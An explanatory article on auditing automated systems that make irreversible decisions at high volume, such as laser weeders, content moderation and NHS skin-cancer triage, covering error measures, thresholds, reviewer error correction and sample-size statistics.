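# Auditing Autonomous Systems That Make Irreversible Selective Decisions at High Volume

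## What these machines decide and how they go wrong

Some automated systems examine items one at a time and act on a share of them in ways that people can undo only partly or not at all. A weeding robot tells weeds from crop plants and kills the weeds. A moderation system on a social network removes posts that break the rules. A medical triage system examines pictures of skin lesions and discharges patients whose lesions look harmless. Such systems work too fast for anyone to check every decision, so the people responsible for them have to audit them, using samples, complaints and records to learn how often they err. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, present the same difficulty because they can delete files or send money faster than a person can read what they are doing.

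Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder G2 has 24 lasers and can target up to 10,000 weeds a minute (Loria, *AI-powered LaserWeeder scans 150 million images to identify weeds*, 2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts a day, mostly automatically (Meta, *How technology detects violations*, 2023). DERM, a skin cancer system from Skin Analytics, has assessed more than 250,000 patients by the company's count. It began going live across all 18 National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts in South East England in autumn 2026 (Stanciuc, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, 2026).

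The *action* is the step that is hard to undo, such as killing a plant, removing a post or discharging a patient. A *wrongful action* is one the machine should not have taken, such as killing a crop plant, removing a permitted post or discharging a patient with cancer. A *missed action* is a failure to act when the machine should have, such as leaving a weed standing, leaving a violating post up or keeping a healthy patient on the urgent list.

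### One decision in each system

In each of these systems, a model gives an image or a text a score, which is roughly an estimate of how likely the item is to be what the system is meant to find. Software compares the score with a threshold that someone has chosen, and the action depends on whether the score is above or below it.

A weeding machine photographs the ground as it passes, and a neural network marks each plant, classes it as crop or weed, and works out where to aim. UW–Madison Extension's *Robotics and automation for weed management* describes a laser weeder that locates each weed's growing point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Intelligent Laser Weeding*, aimed at the stem, because cutting leaves does not eradicate the plant. In their simulated weeding test, aim was a source of error by itself. The system mistook no crop plant for a weed with either aiming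 method, but it eradicated 80.4% of weeds when it aimed at a predicted stem position and 75.4% when it aimed at the middle of a box drawn around the plant. In the field trials that Rutgers University's *Blast Them* describes, the margin for error was small because weeds stood half a centimetre from crop seedlings.

On a platform, a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022). The post then stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's rulings, describes a mistaken removal in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Someone posted a picture on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign popular in Brazil. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples, and a classifier trained to find nudity removed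 it. Meta's rules allow nudity for medical and educational purposes, but the automated system failed to recognise that context, even though the words "Breast Cancer" were at the top of the picture in Portuguese.

DERM assesses patients whose family doctor has urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant photographs the lesion close up with a smartphone and a special lens, and DERM assigns a label such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or benign. According to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), DERM outputs the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion meets, so a growth that is probably harmless is still labelled melanoma if it meets the melanoma threshold. The hospital can discharge the patient only if DERM labels every lesion benign.

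### What people can undo

Killing a crop plant is irreversible, so Liu and colleagues want very few false positives, meaning crop plants taken for weeds. Missing a weed is a less serious error. Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor*, a student project on a sprayer for rice fields, call it recoverable because a later pass can still catch the weed. But a small weed missed in one spraying may be too large to control by the next. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial Sprayer Efficiency for Application Success on Targeted Weeds*, point out that young Palmer amaranth, a common pigweed, can grow up to 29 cm in a week, that herbicide controls weeds above about 8 cm poorly, and that growers usually wait 14 days between sprayings.

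Posts are easier to bring back. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) confirms that users can appeal a removal, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says that EU law obliges platforms to tell users about each removal and give reasons. But a post can be restored too late to serve its purpose. A Pink October picture that comes back in December, for example, has missed its campaign. The Oversight Board also warns that violations recorded by automated systems can pile up fast enough to disable an account. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears through removals.

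Correcting a wrong discharge depends on the patient noticing something, although discharge looks like the most reversible of the three actions because the patient is free to return. Discharged patients are advised to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes or causes concern, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. If the lesion is a cancer, it may have reached a later stage by the time they return. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* cites evidence that the British target of seeing urgent patients within two weeks improved average five-year melanoma survival by 20%. The comparison is with historical data, so better treatment may account for part of the gain, but it supports the view that a delay of weeks can affect survival.

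### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical field of 200,000 crop plants and 1,000,000 weeds, a weeding machine kills 950,000 weeds and 2,000 crop plants. The crop plants make up 0.21% of its 952,000 kills, and a seller could truthfully advertise that error rate. But the grower has lost 1% of the crop, and 50,000 weeds are still standing.

*Precision* is the share of actions that were right, here 950,000 out of 952,000, or 99.79%. Platforms typically report this figure, according to Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. *Recall* is the share of items deserving the action that received it, here 950,000 out of 1,000,000 weeds, or 95%. A system can have high precision and low recall. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 83.7% of the warning labels the social network's service attached to posts were right (precision), but only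 22.2% of harmful posts received one (recall).

The 1% of the crop that died is a third measure, whose denominator is the plants that should have survived. The choice of denominator can completely change how common mistakes appear. For July to September 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the same mistakes, wrongful removals, at about one in ten of all removals and less than one in a thousand of all posts.

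Medicine calls the share of ill people whom a test flags its *sensitivity*, and the share of healthy people whom it clears its *specificity*. If weeds stand in for illness, the machine in the invented field has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. Precision also depends on *prevalence*, the share of all items that are of the kind being sought. Weeds make up 83% of the plants in the invented field. Violent and graphic content had a prevalence of 0.15% to 0.16% on Facebook in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

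Suppose a moderation system could tell violating posts from permitted ones exactly as well as the weeder tells weeds from crops, and it reviewed a million posts, of which 0.15% break the rules. It would catch 1,425 of the 1,500 violating posts, but it would also remove 1% of the 998,500 permitted ones, which is 9,985. Its precision would be 12.5%, compared with the weeder's 99.79% in the field. A buyer can therefore learn little about one setting from a precision figure measured in another unless the figure comes with the prevalence.

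Comparisons with medical triage can also mislead, because the medical measure that corresponds to precision depends on which cases a system acts on. Weeders and moderation systems act on the items they flag, so their precision corresponds to the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are ill. A triage system that discharges patients acts on those it clears, so its precision is the *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared people who are healthy.

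| Question | Weeder or moderation system | Triage system that discharges |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the actions was right (precision)? | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
| What share of the items deserving the action received it (recall)? | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| What share of the items to be spared suffered the action? | 100% minus specificity | 100% minus sensitivity |

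*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that the second version of DERM, at the Birmingham hospitals, had a positive predictive value of 58.3% for lesions needing referral and a negative predictive value of 93.2%. The negative predictive value is the right measure of precision here because it covers the lesions DERM cleared. The 58.3%, which is easily mistaken for that measure, covers the lesions it kept in the urgent queue. The lesions DERM wrongly cleared were precancers and other abnormal growths, and none was a cancer.

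A machine can also have a high negative predictive value simply because few patients have the disease. About 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, according to *Committee papers* from NICE, the institute that advises the NHS on new treatments and devices. A machine that discharged every one of those patients unseen would have a negative predictive value of 94% for cancer and a sensitivity of zero.

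### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a weeder kill fewer crop plants but leave more weeds, and lowering it does the reverse. The table adds two invented threshold settings for the field described above.

| Threshold | Weeds killed | Crop plants killed | Share of kills that were wrong | Weeds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 850,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Middle | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0.21% | 50,000 |
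| Low | 990,000 | 12,000 | 1.2% | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle kills 100,000 more weeds and 1,600 more crop plants, or about 62 weeds per crop plant lost. Lowering it from middle to low kills only four weeds for each additional crop plant lost. As the threshold falls, the remaining weeds are the ones that look most like the crop, so killing each one means losing more crop plants. A better model can reduce both missed weeds and lost crop plants, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

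The right trade-off between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. Let *p* be the probability that an item deserves the action, *W* the harm of a wrongful action and *M* the harm of a missed one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from acting and *p* × *M* from holding back, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If losing a crop plant is nine times as bad as leaving a weed, the machine should fire only above 0.9, and the middle of the three settings in the table does the least total harm. If losing a crop plant is a hundred times as bad, the high setting does the least. The rule assumes that the model's score is an accurate probability, which it may not be.

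Avent and colleagues measured one side of this trade-off on See & Spray, a John Deere system that opens its nozzles only where it detects weeds. Its estimated chance of treating pigweeds 2.5 cm tall and wide between soybean rows was 91.1% at a threshold of 0.4, 73.3% at 0.7 and 53.2% at 0.9. At a threshold of zero, it sprayed the whole area. The settings date from 2022, and Deere has since updated the system. Deere and its subsidiary paid for the research. The operator sees a scale from "lowest" to "highest" sensitivity but never learns the threshold behind it, which bears directly on auditing.

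The soybean and cotton in those trials tolerated the herbicide, so a false alarm mostly wasted spray, and a low threshold made sense. With a laser, or a herbicide that kills rice, a false alarm can kill the crop, so a higher threshold makes more sense. Merryman-Smith and colleagues gave their rice sprayer separate thresholds for each class of plant and a veto that blocks spraying wherever the model detects rice. The veto protects only rice that the model detects confidently, because the software treats all other ground as possible weed. They tested the design in simulation and on sample images but did not measure its detection accuracy.

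Platforms set the tradeoff between wrongful removals and missed violations by policy. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down, and acknowledged the tradeoff that they would catch less bad material. The filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, where a miss does the most harm, and Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported them.

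In triage, a wrongful action means discharging a patient who has cancer, which can be fatal. DERM's makers therefore set its thresholds to find at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and the number of discharges depends on those thresholds. Missed actions, which keep healthy patients in the urgent queue, also do harm. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that some health professionals told the committee that labelling low-risk lesions as high risk could lead to more biopsies. Healthy patients in the queue also take appointments from others. According to NHS England, 120,000 people in 2023/24 waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

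### Small rates and large counts

At 10,000 plants a minute, the invented field takes about an hour and a half, and an error rate of 0.21% means 21 dead crop plants a minute. Checking every kill is not feasible. The agronomists who worked for Liu and colleagues needed an average of 135 seconds to mark one weed and its stem in a photograph. At that pace, checking 952,000 kills would take about 35,700 hours. At five seconds each, it would still take more than 1,300 hours.

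NHS England reports over 650,000 urgent skin referrals a year and expects DERM to be able to discharge around 30% of cases. Nationwide, that would be about 195,000 patients a year, and for every 0.1% of them discharged wrongly, 195 people with cancer would be sent home. Meta's quarterly figure for wrongful removals is less than 0.1% of posts. That figure covers hundreds of billions of posts, so it allows for up to 100 million mistakes per hundred billion.

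Machine errors also tend to occur together because every copy of the software has the same fault, whereas a tired human reviewer spoils only one day's work. A bug in Meta's enforcement systems in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period".

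## Defining an error and keeping the evidence

Before counting errors, an auditor has to define what counts as one decision, which decisions the audit covers, and how to establish that a decision was a mistake. Changing any of these definitions can change the error rate even if the machine stays the same.

### Unit and slice

The *unit* is the thing the auditor counts, such as a plant, post, account, lesion or patient. If a triage system discharges 1,000 patients with two lesions each, and ten of them have a cancer in one lesion, it has wrongly cleared 0.5% of the lesions and wrongly discharged 1% of the patients. The patient is the better unit here because the hospital discharges whole patients. The natural unit varies between online platforms. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) suggests counting posts or comments on Reddit,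 videos on YouTube, and views on Snapchat, where most content is not public.

Every figure in a calculation has to use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions in conversation, estimated that an automated judge understated the agents' defects by a factor of roughly three to six. The estimate combined the share of defect patterns the judge caught with the share of conversational turns it flagged. Because patterns and turns are different units, the paper offers this factor only as an order of magnitude.

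A *slice* is a set of decisions that the auditor declares in advance and audits together. It covers one task, place, period and software version. Wei and colleagues' figures for Reddit, where communities moderate themselves, show why place matters. In the same month, moderators removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in a politics community and at most about 84% in a legal advice community, so an average would have described neither community. Declaring the slice in advance stops an operator from picking its best field or month afterwards.

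### The reference standard

The *reference standard* is the judgement or test against which the auditor scores the machine's decision. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Reference standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical test | A laboratory examines tissue from a lesion | Often impossible after the action; posts have no equivalent |
| Later outcome | A discharged patient returns with cancer | Slow, and silent about errors that nobody discovers |
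| Panel of experts | Several agronomists identify a plant from a photograph | Expensive, and the experts may share a blind spot |
| Single reviewer | One moderator rechecks a removal | The verdict depends on who reviews |
| Operator's own policy | A reviewer checks a removal against the platform's rules | Cannot reveal a bad rule |

The choice of reference standard can greatly change a product's measured performance. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed AI systems that look for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the standard was an agreed human reading of the same image, and 47.9% when it was a blinded reading of a three-dimensional scan. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but ordinary dental X-rays do miss much of this disease.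 In a comparison with tissue from cadavers, a single X-ray view revealed 27% of cases and the three-dimensional scan 89%. An AI system can therefore agree with a dentist's reading of an X-ray when both have missed the disease. Of the 44 studies in the review, 34 either used a reading of the same image as the standard or left their standard unclear.

An expert who identifies a seedling from the weeder's own photograph has the same limitation. The expert can judge whether the machine's identification was reasonable given the photograph, but may need more evidence than the machine had to establish whether the plant was really a weed. An auditor should decide in advance which of these to measure and give the judge the evidence it requires.

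In either case the judge should not see the machine's verdict, because it may sway them. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tests AI on photographs of discarded data-centre hardware. Its human annotators saw an AI model's suggestions, so the paper treats their agreement as only a rough guide to errors in the labels.

Judges also need a way to record that they cannot decide. The experts who labelled two collections of weed photographs, *Ground-based imagery dataset for early weed classification in tomato crops* and *Drone imagery dataset for early-season weed classification in maize and tomato crops*, skipped plants they could not identify with confidence. That keeps training data clean, but an audit that did the same would leave out the plants a machine is most likely to misjudge. If judges examine 1,000 kills, find ten wrongful and cannot decide on 30, the audit should report an error rate of 1% to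 4%.

### Wrong by the rule and wrong

An action can follow the operator's rule and still be wrong. A weeder told to kill everything except lettuce follows its rule when it kills a flower the grower wanted to keep. The gap between what the rules require and what people think is right can be wide on online platforms. For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post twice, once against Facebook's standards and once by their own opinion, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. They found no violation of the standards in 59% of judgements, and in 71% they saw no reason to remove the post.

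The 59% measures mistakes under Facebook's own rule, as these annotators understood it from short Arabic definitions. The further 12 percentage points measure net disagreement with the rule itself, which better enforcement would not remove. Neither figure is an error rate for Facebook, because users who felt wronged chose which posts to submit.

Rules also change, so the auditor has to record which version applied to each decision. Magdy and colleagues recount that Facebook used to ban posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", or "martyr", and that in July 2024 it reported lifting the ban except where a post broke another rule. The same removal could be right under the old rule and wrong under the new one. In Europe the auditor must also choose whether to judge decisions against the platform's terms or the law. Wei and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act covers both illegal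 content and content that breaks a platform's terms, and that the terms are easier to audit against because the platform has already turned them into working rules.

### Saving the evidence before the action

The action often destroys the evidence needed to judge whether it was correct. Nobody can tell from a burnt seedling whether it was a carrot or a weed, and deleting a post may also remove the picture or replies that explained it. Magdy and colleagues received 588 submissions from users but had to discard 140 because the users had only described the post or had left out its picture.

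Researchers who work from public records have the same trouble. Because the archive of removed Reddit comments was incomplete, Wei and colleagues had to assume that every removal was correct, so their removal rates are upper limits. They also could not isolate the automated systems, because the records did not show whether a person or a program had removed a comment. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied logs covering 3.7 million comments from 24 Reddit communities and found an interpretable reason for the moderators' decisions on only 594,000 of them.

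A usable decision record contains the input exactly as the machine received it, plus enough of the surroundings for a person to judge it, such as the neighbouring plants or the conversation around a post. It also includes the score and the threshold, so an auditor can tell a confident mistake from a marginal one and work out what a different threshold would have done. The software version, time and place identify the slice the decision belongs to. The record also includes the action and whether a machine or a person took it. Even in medicine, developers do not always document these things. According to *TRIAGE*, a paper on how to assess and report medical AI, studies of diagnostic systems frequently omit how the threshold was chosen.

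The system has to write the record before it acts. It also has to keep records for at least a random sample of the items it spares, or nobody can check later for items it should have acted on. Storage is a minor obstacle. If a cropped photograph takes 50 kilobytes, photographs of the 952,000 kills in the hypothetical field from the previous section would take up about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

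### How often reviewers disagree

Reviewers make mistakes even with good records. *Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators judged the same comments and disagreed on 23% and 13% of them. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 13.5% of actions were in cases where moderators had overruled one another, although these communities were mostly political or controversial. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore what the bot had removed. The study treats the last action as the truth, so by that standard a removal that nobody looked at again counts as correct.

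Clinicians disagree too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists examined tissue images from 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and the panel's verdict differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9%. Standards can also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists re-examined 20-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnosis, and diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the moles originally labelled atypical.

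Agreement on plant labels depends heavily on the task and the image. Experts who checked disease labels for *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) agreed 99.3% of the time. People who outlined wheat plants for *Outdoor Plant Segmentation With Deep Learning for High-Throughput Field Phenotyping* did well in even light and worse in shadow, where it was hard to tell plant from soil.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

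When wrongful actions are rare, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 1% of a machine's actions are wrongful, and reviewers miss 20% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the correct ones. In an audit of 10,000 actions, they catch 80 of the 100 wrongful actions but also flag 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. They therefore report 278 wrongful actions, or 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate. Of the actions they flag, 71% were correct.

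If the auditor knows how often the reviewers err, simple algebra recovers the truth. Let *w* be the true share of wrongful actions, *m* the share of these that reviewers miss, and *f* the share of right actions that they falsely condemn. The audit will then report

reported rate = *w* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*) × *f*

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In medical terms, 1 − *m* is the reviewers' sensitivity and 1 − *f* is their specificity.

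### Estimating the reviewers' error rates

The most direct way to measure *m* and *f* is to slip cases with known answers in among the real ones. Magdy and colleagues wrote 50 such posts, half of them clear violations and half clearly harmless, and excluded annotators who got fewer than 80% right. Those who passed averaged 94%. Obvious cases help catch careless annotators, but they make reviewers look more accurate than they are on real, ambiguous posts. Known cases used to estimate *m* and *f* have to be as hard as the real ones, and their answers should come from a stronger reference standard.

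Blind repeats measure how consistent one reviewer is. In *Citizen crowds and experts*, Giuffrida, Chen and colleagues (2018) rotated or flipped photographs of plants so that people counting the leaves would not recognise them the second time. An experienced observer's two counts differed by 0.29 leaves on average, while experienced observers differed from one another by 0.37. Blind repeats do not reveal mistakes that a reviewer makes the same way both times.

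Agreement between reviewers has the same limitation. *A Multi-Modal Dataset for Automated Phenological Stage Mapping in Actinidia chinensis*, a collection of kiwifruit photographs, reports good agreement between two annotators but warns that this does not rule out a systematic bias. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer dominates. Two reviewers who had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently would agree on 96% of actions but have a kappa of only 0.22. If half the actions were wrongful, the same reviewers would agree on only 82%, but their kappa would rise to 0.63.

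An auditor can also have someone recheck a sample of verdicts. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports such a check of 500 expert labels. The researchers, who were not trained raters, judged that up to 2% of the "violating" labels and 8% of the "non-violating" ones might be wrong. These percentages cannot be used directly as *f* and *m* in the formula, because they are shares of the reviewers' verdicts, whereas *f* and *m* are shares of the actions that were truly right or truly wrongful. In the example above, reviewers condemn only 2% of right actions, but 71% of their condemnations are mistaken.

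### Why the correction can fail

When wrongful actions are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on *f*. The table keeps the reported rate at 2.78% and *m* at 20%, and varies only the assumed *f*.

| Assumed share of right actions condemned (*f*) | Corrected share of wrongful actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25% |
| 2% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 3% | −0.29% |

The negative result is impossible, so the assumed error rates cannot fit the audit's data. Varying *m* has much less effect. Raising it from 20% to 30% moves the corrected figure only from 1% to 1.15%.

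Suppose the auditor tested the reviewers on 500 right actions and they judged ten of them wrong. The estimate of *f* is 2%, but the plausible range runs from about 1% to 3.6%, which covers every row of the table. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. For an audit of 10,000 actions, with reviewers tested on 500 known right actions and 500 known wrong ones, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points on an estimate of 1%. If the reviewers' error rates were known exactly, it would be about 0.2. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating *f* on only 500 right actions, so auditing more of the machine's decisions would barely reduce it.

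Edwards and colleagues give a starker example, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, because the test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 people. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that users of the correction often treat such error rates as certain. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new random samples from both the audited decisions and the known cases, and recalculates the corrected rate each time to measure how much it varies.

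The correction also becomes less stable as reviewers get worse, because the divisor 1 − *m* − *f* shrinks towards zero and magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI reviewers and found that error rates measured on one system's answers did not always hold for another's. On a set of biology questions, one AI judge had a divisor of 0.38 when it graded one model and 0.09 when it graded another. Using the same error rates for both models could even produce a confident result that ranked the better one lower. Auditors should therefore remeasure their reviewers' error rates when a new software version changes the kinds of mistakes the reviewers have to spot.

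No correction can help when the reviewer finds no defects. In *Catching One in Five*, an automated judge flagged none in a set of conversations where people confirmed 23, and the correction formula gave zero or less.

When errors are rare, it is often better to remove false condemnations than to estimate how many there are. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used AI to search police crash reports for pregnancies and harm to fetuses, takes a related approach. Such cases appear in only around one report in a thousand, so the study applied the correction only within a group of reports where they were far more common, to keep false alarms from outnumbering them. In the invented audit, a panel could re-examine all 278 condemned actions and throw out the 198 condemned by mistake. That would leave 80 confirmed errors, or 0.8% of the actions reviewed. This figure is still too low, because the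 reviewers cleared another 20 wrongful actions. Those make up only about one in 500 of the 9,722 cleared actions, so finding enough of them to estimate their rate would take a large second sample.

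## Choosing how many decisions to check

The number of actions reviewers should check depends on how common wrongful actions are and how precisely the auditor needs to know their rate. It depends very little on how many actions the machine has taken.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every action in the slice has the same chance of selection. The auditor numbers the actions, and a computer picks, say, 3,600 at random. The first 3,600 kills of the morning would be a poor substitute because the light may change by the afternoon. A batch chosen by the operator would also be a poor substitute. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of very large online platforms, requires auditors to choose samples without interference from the platform and to justify the sample size in their report. It sets no minimum number or percentage.

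Software can also draw the sample as it goes, before anyone knows how many actions there will be. In the simplest form, it gives each action a random number and keeps the 3,600 actions with the lowest numbers so far. Whenever it stops, those actions are a random sample of everything it has processed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a version of this method every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks the rules. Pinterest gives risky and widely viewed content a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this in the estimate.

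### The margin of error

Suppose a moderation system removes a million posts in a month, and reviewers find 86 wrongful removals in a random sample of 3,600. The estimated error rate is 2.4%, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, should include the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version, the *Wald interval*, is

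*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the number of actions checked. Here it gives 2.4% plus or minus half a percentage point. To plan an audit, the auditor turns the formula round. For a margin of *h*, the number of checks is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*², which comes to about 3,600 for an expected rate of 2.4% and a margin of half a point. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

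Neither formula contains *N*, the total number of actions. *N* affects the margin only through the *finite population correction*, which multiplies the margin by roughly √(1 − *n*/*N*). OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* explains that the correction is for samples that make up a large part of a small population. The table shows the corrected margin for 3,600 checks at an error rate of 2.4%.

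| Actions in the slice | Share checked | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 3.6% | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.36% | 0.50 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0036% | 0.50 |

A random check has a 2.4% chance of selecting a wrongful action whether the system took a million actions or a hundred million, so it is equally informative in both cases.

### Intervals for rare errors

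The Wald interval is unreliable when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, the formula gives a rate of zero with a margin of zero, however few actions the reviewers checked. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that larger samples do not reliably fix this. For a true rate of 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 checks but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With 592 checks, a sample with exactly one error gives an upper limit just under 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate, and about 15% of samples have exactly one error.

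The *Wilson interval* avoids most of this trouble. It includes the rates that are compatible with the observed result, judging each by how much samples would vary if it were the true rate. For one error in 592 checks, the Wald interval runs from an impossible −0.16% to 0.50%, and the Wilson interval from 0.03% to 0.95%. The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, runs from 0.004% to 0.94%. It includes the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples and a simpler adjustment for samples above 40. For a 95% interval, this adjustment adds roughly two errors and two correct actions to the counts before applying the Wald formula.

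With 86 errors in 3,600 checks, the choice between Wald and Wilson intervals hardly matters, since the Wald interval is 1.89% to 2.89% and the Wilson interval is 1.94% to 2.94%. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that platforms often work at a precision near 99%, where Wald intervals from moderate samples are too narrow.

Rare errors also take more checks to measure. A margin of half a percentage point is useful when the error rate is 2.4%, but too wide when it is 0.1%. An auditor needs a sample containing about 96 errors to estimate a rate to within a fifth of its value. That takes about 4,000 checks at a rate of 2.4% and about 96,000 at 0.1%.

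### When the sample contains no errors

If a share *w* of actions is wrongful, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *w* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. After 300 clean checks, for example, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of actions are wrongful. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the rule for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and credit it to the statistician James Hanley. They urge surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications.

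To show that a machine's error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 checks without an error. If the plan allows one error, the number rises to about 4,740. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the sample whenever an error appears would give a bad machine extra chances to pass.

The same formula shows why a small number of checks can expose widespread failure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question AI researchers about selected pieces of work that AI did for them, to test whether the researchers understand it. If the researchers failed to understand a quarter of the work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one they didn't understand.

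The rule of three gives a pessimistic limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose reviewers make 300 clean checks in each of 24 languages that have equal numbers of removals. Each language has a limit of 1%, so averaging them gives an overall limit of 1%. Pooling the 7,200 clean checks gives a limit of about 0.04%.

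### Does sampling fail as volume grows?

A common complaint about sampled review is that people check a smaller share of decisions as machines make more of them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it adopts AI, while its review team stays the same size. Reviewers who once checked 10% of decisions may end up checking 5%. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, also lists the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier.

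The complaint is wrong if it is about how well the insurer can measure its error rate. The insurer used to check 10% of 1,000 decisions a week, which is 100 checks, and now checks 5% of 5,000, which is 250. At a true error rate of 2.4%, the larger sample reduces the standard error from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.9. If the team had kept checking 100 decisions a week, only 2% of the new total, the standard error would still be about 1.5 points.

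But if reviewers are also meant to catch and correct mistakes, the share of decisions they check does matter. At an error rate of 2.4%, the insurer goes from 24 mistakes a week to 120. The reviewers catch two or three of the 24 and about six of the 120, so the number left uncorrected rises from about 22 to 114.

Random checks are an inefficient way to catch mistakes if the machine's confidence scores help identify doubtful decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision with a score below a threshold to a reviewer and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so that reviewers see more decisions, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen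 target without assuming that the confidence scores are accurate. It does assume that reviewers are always right and can correct the errors they find, so they would have to review irreversible decisions before the machine acts on them.

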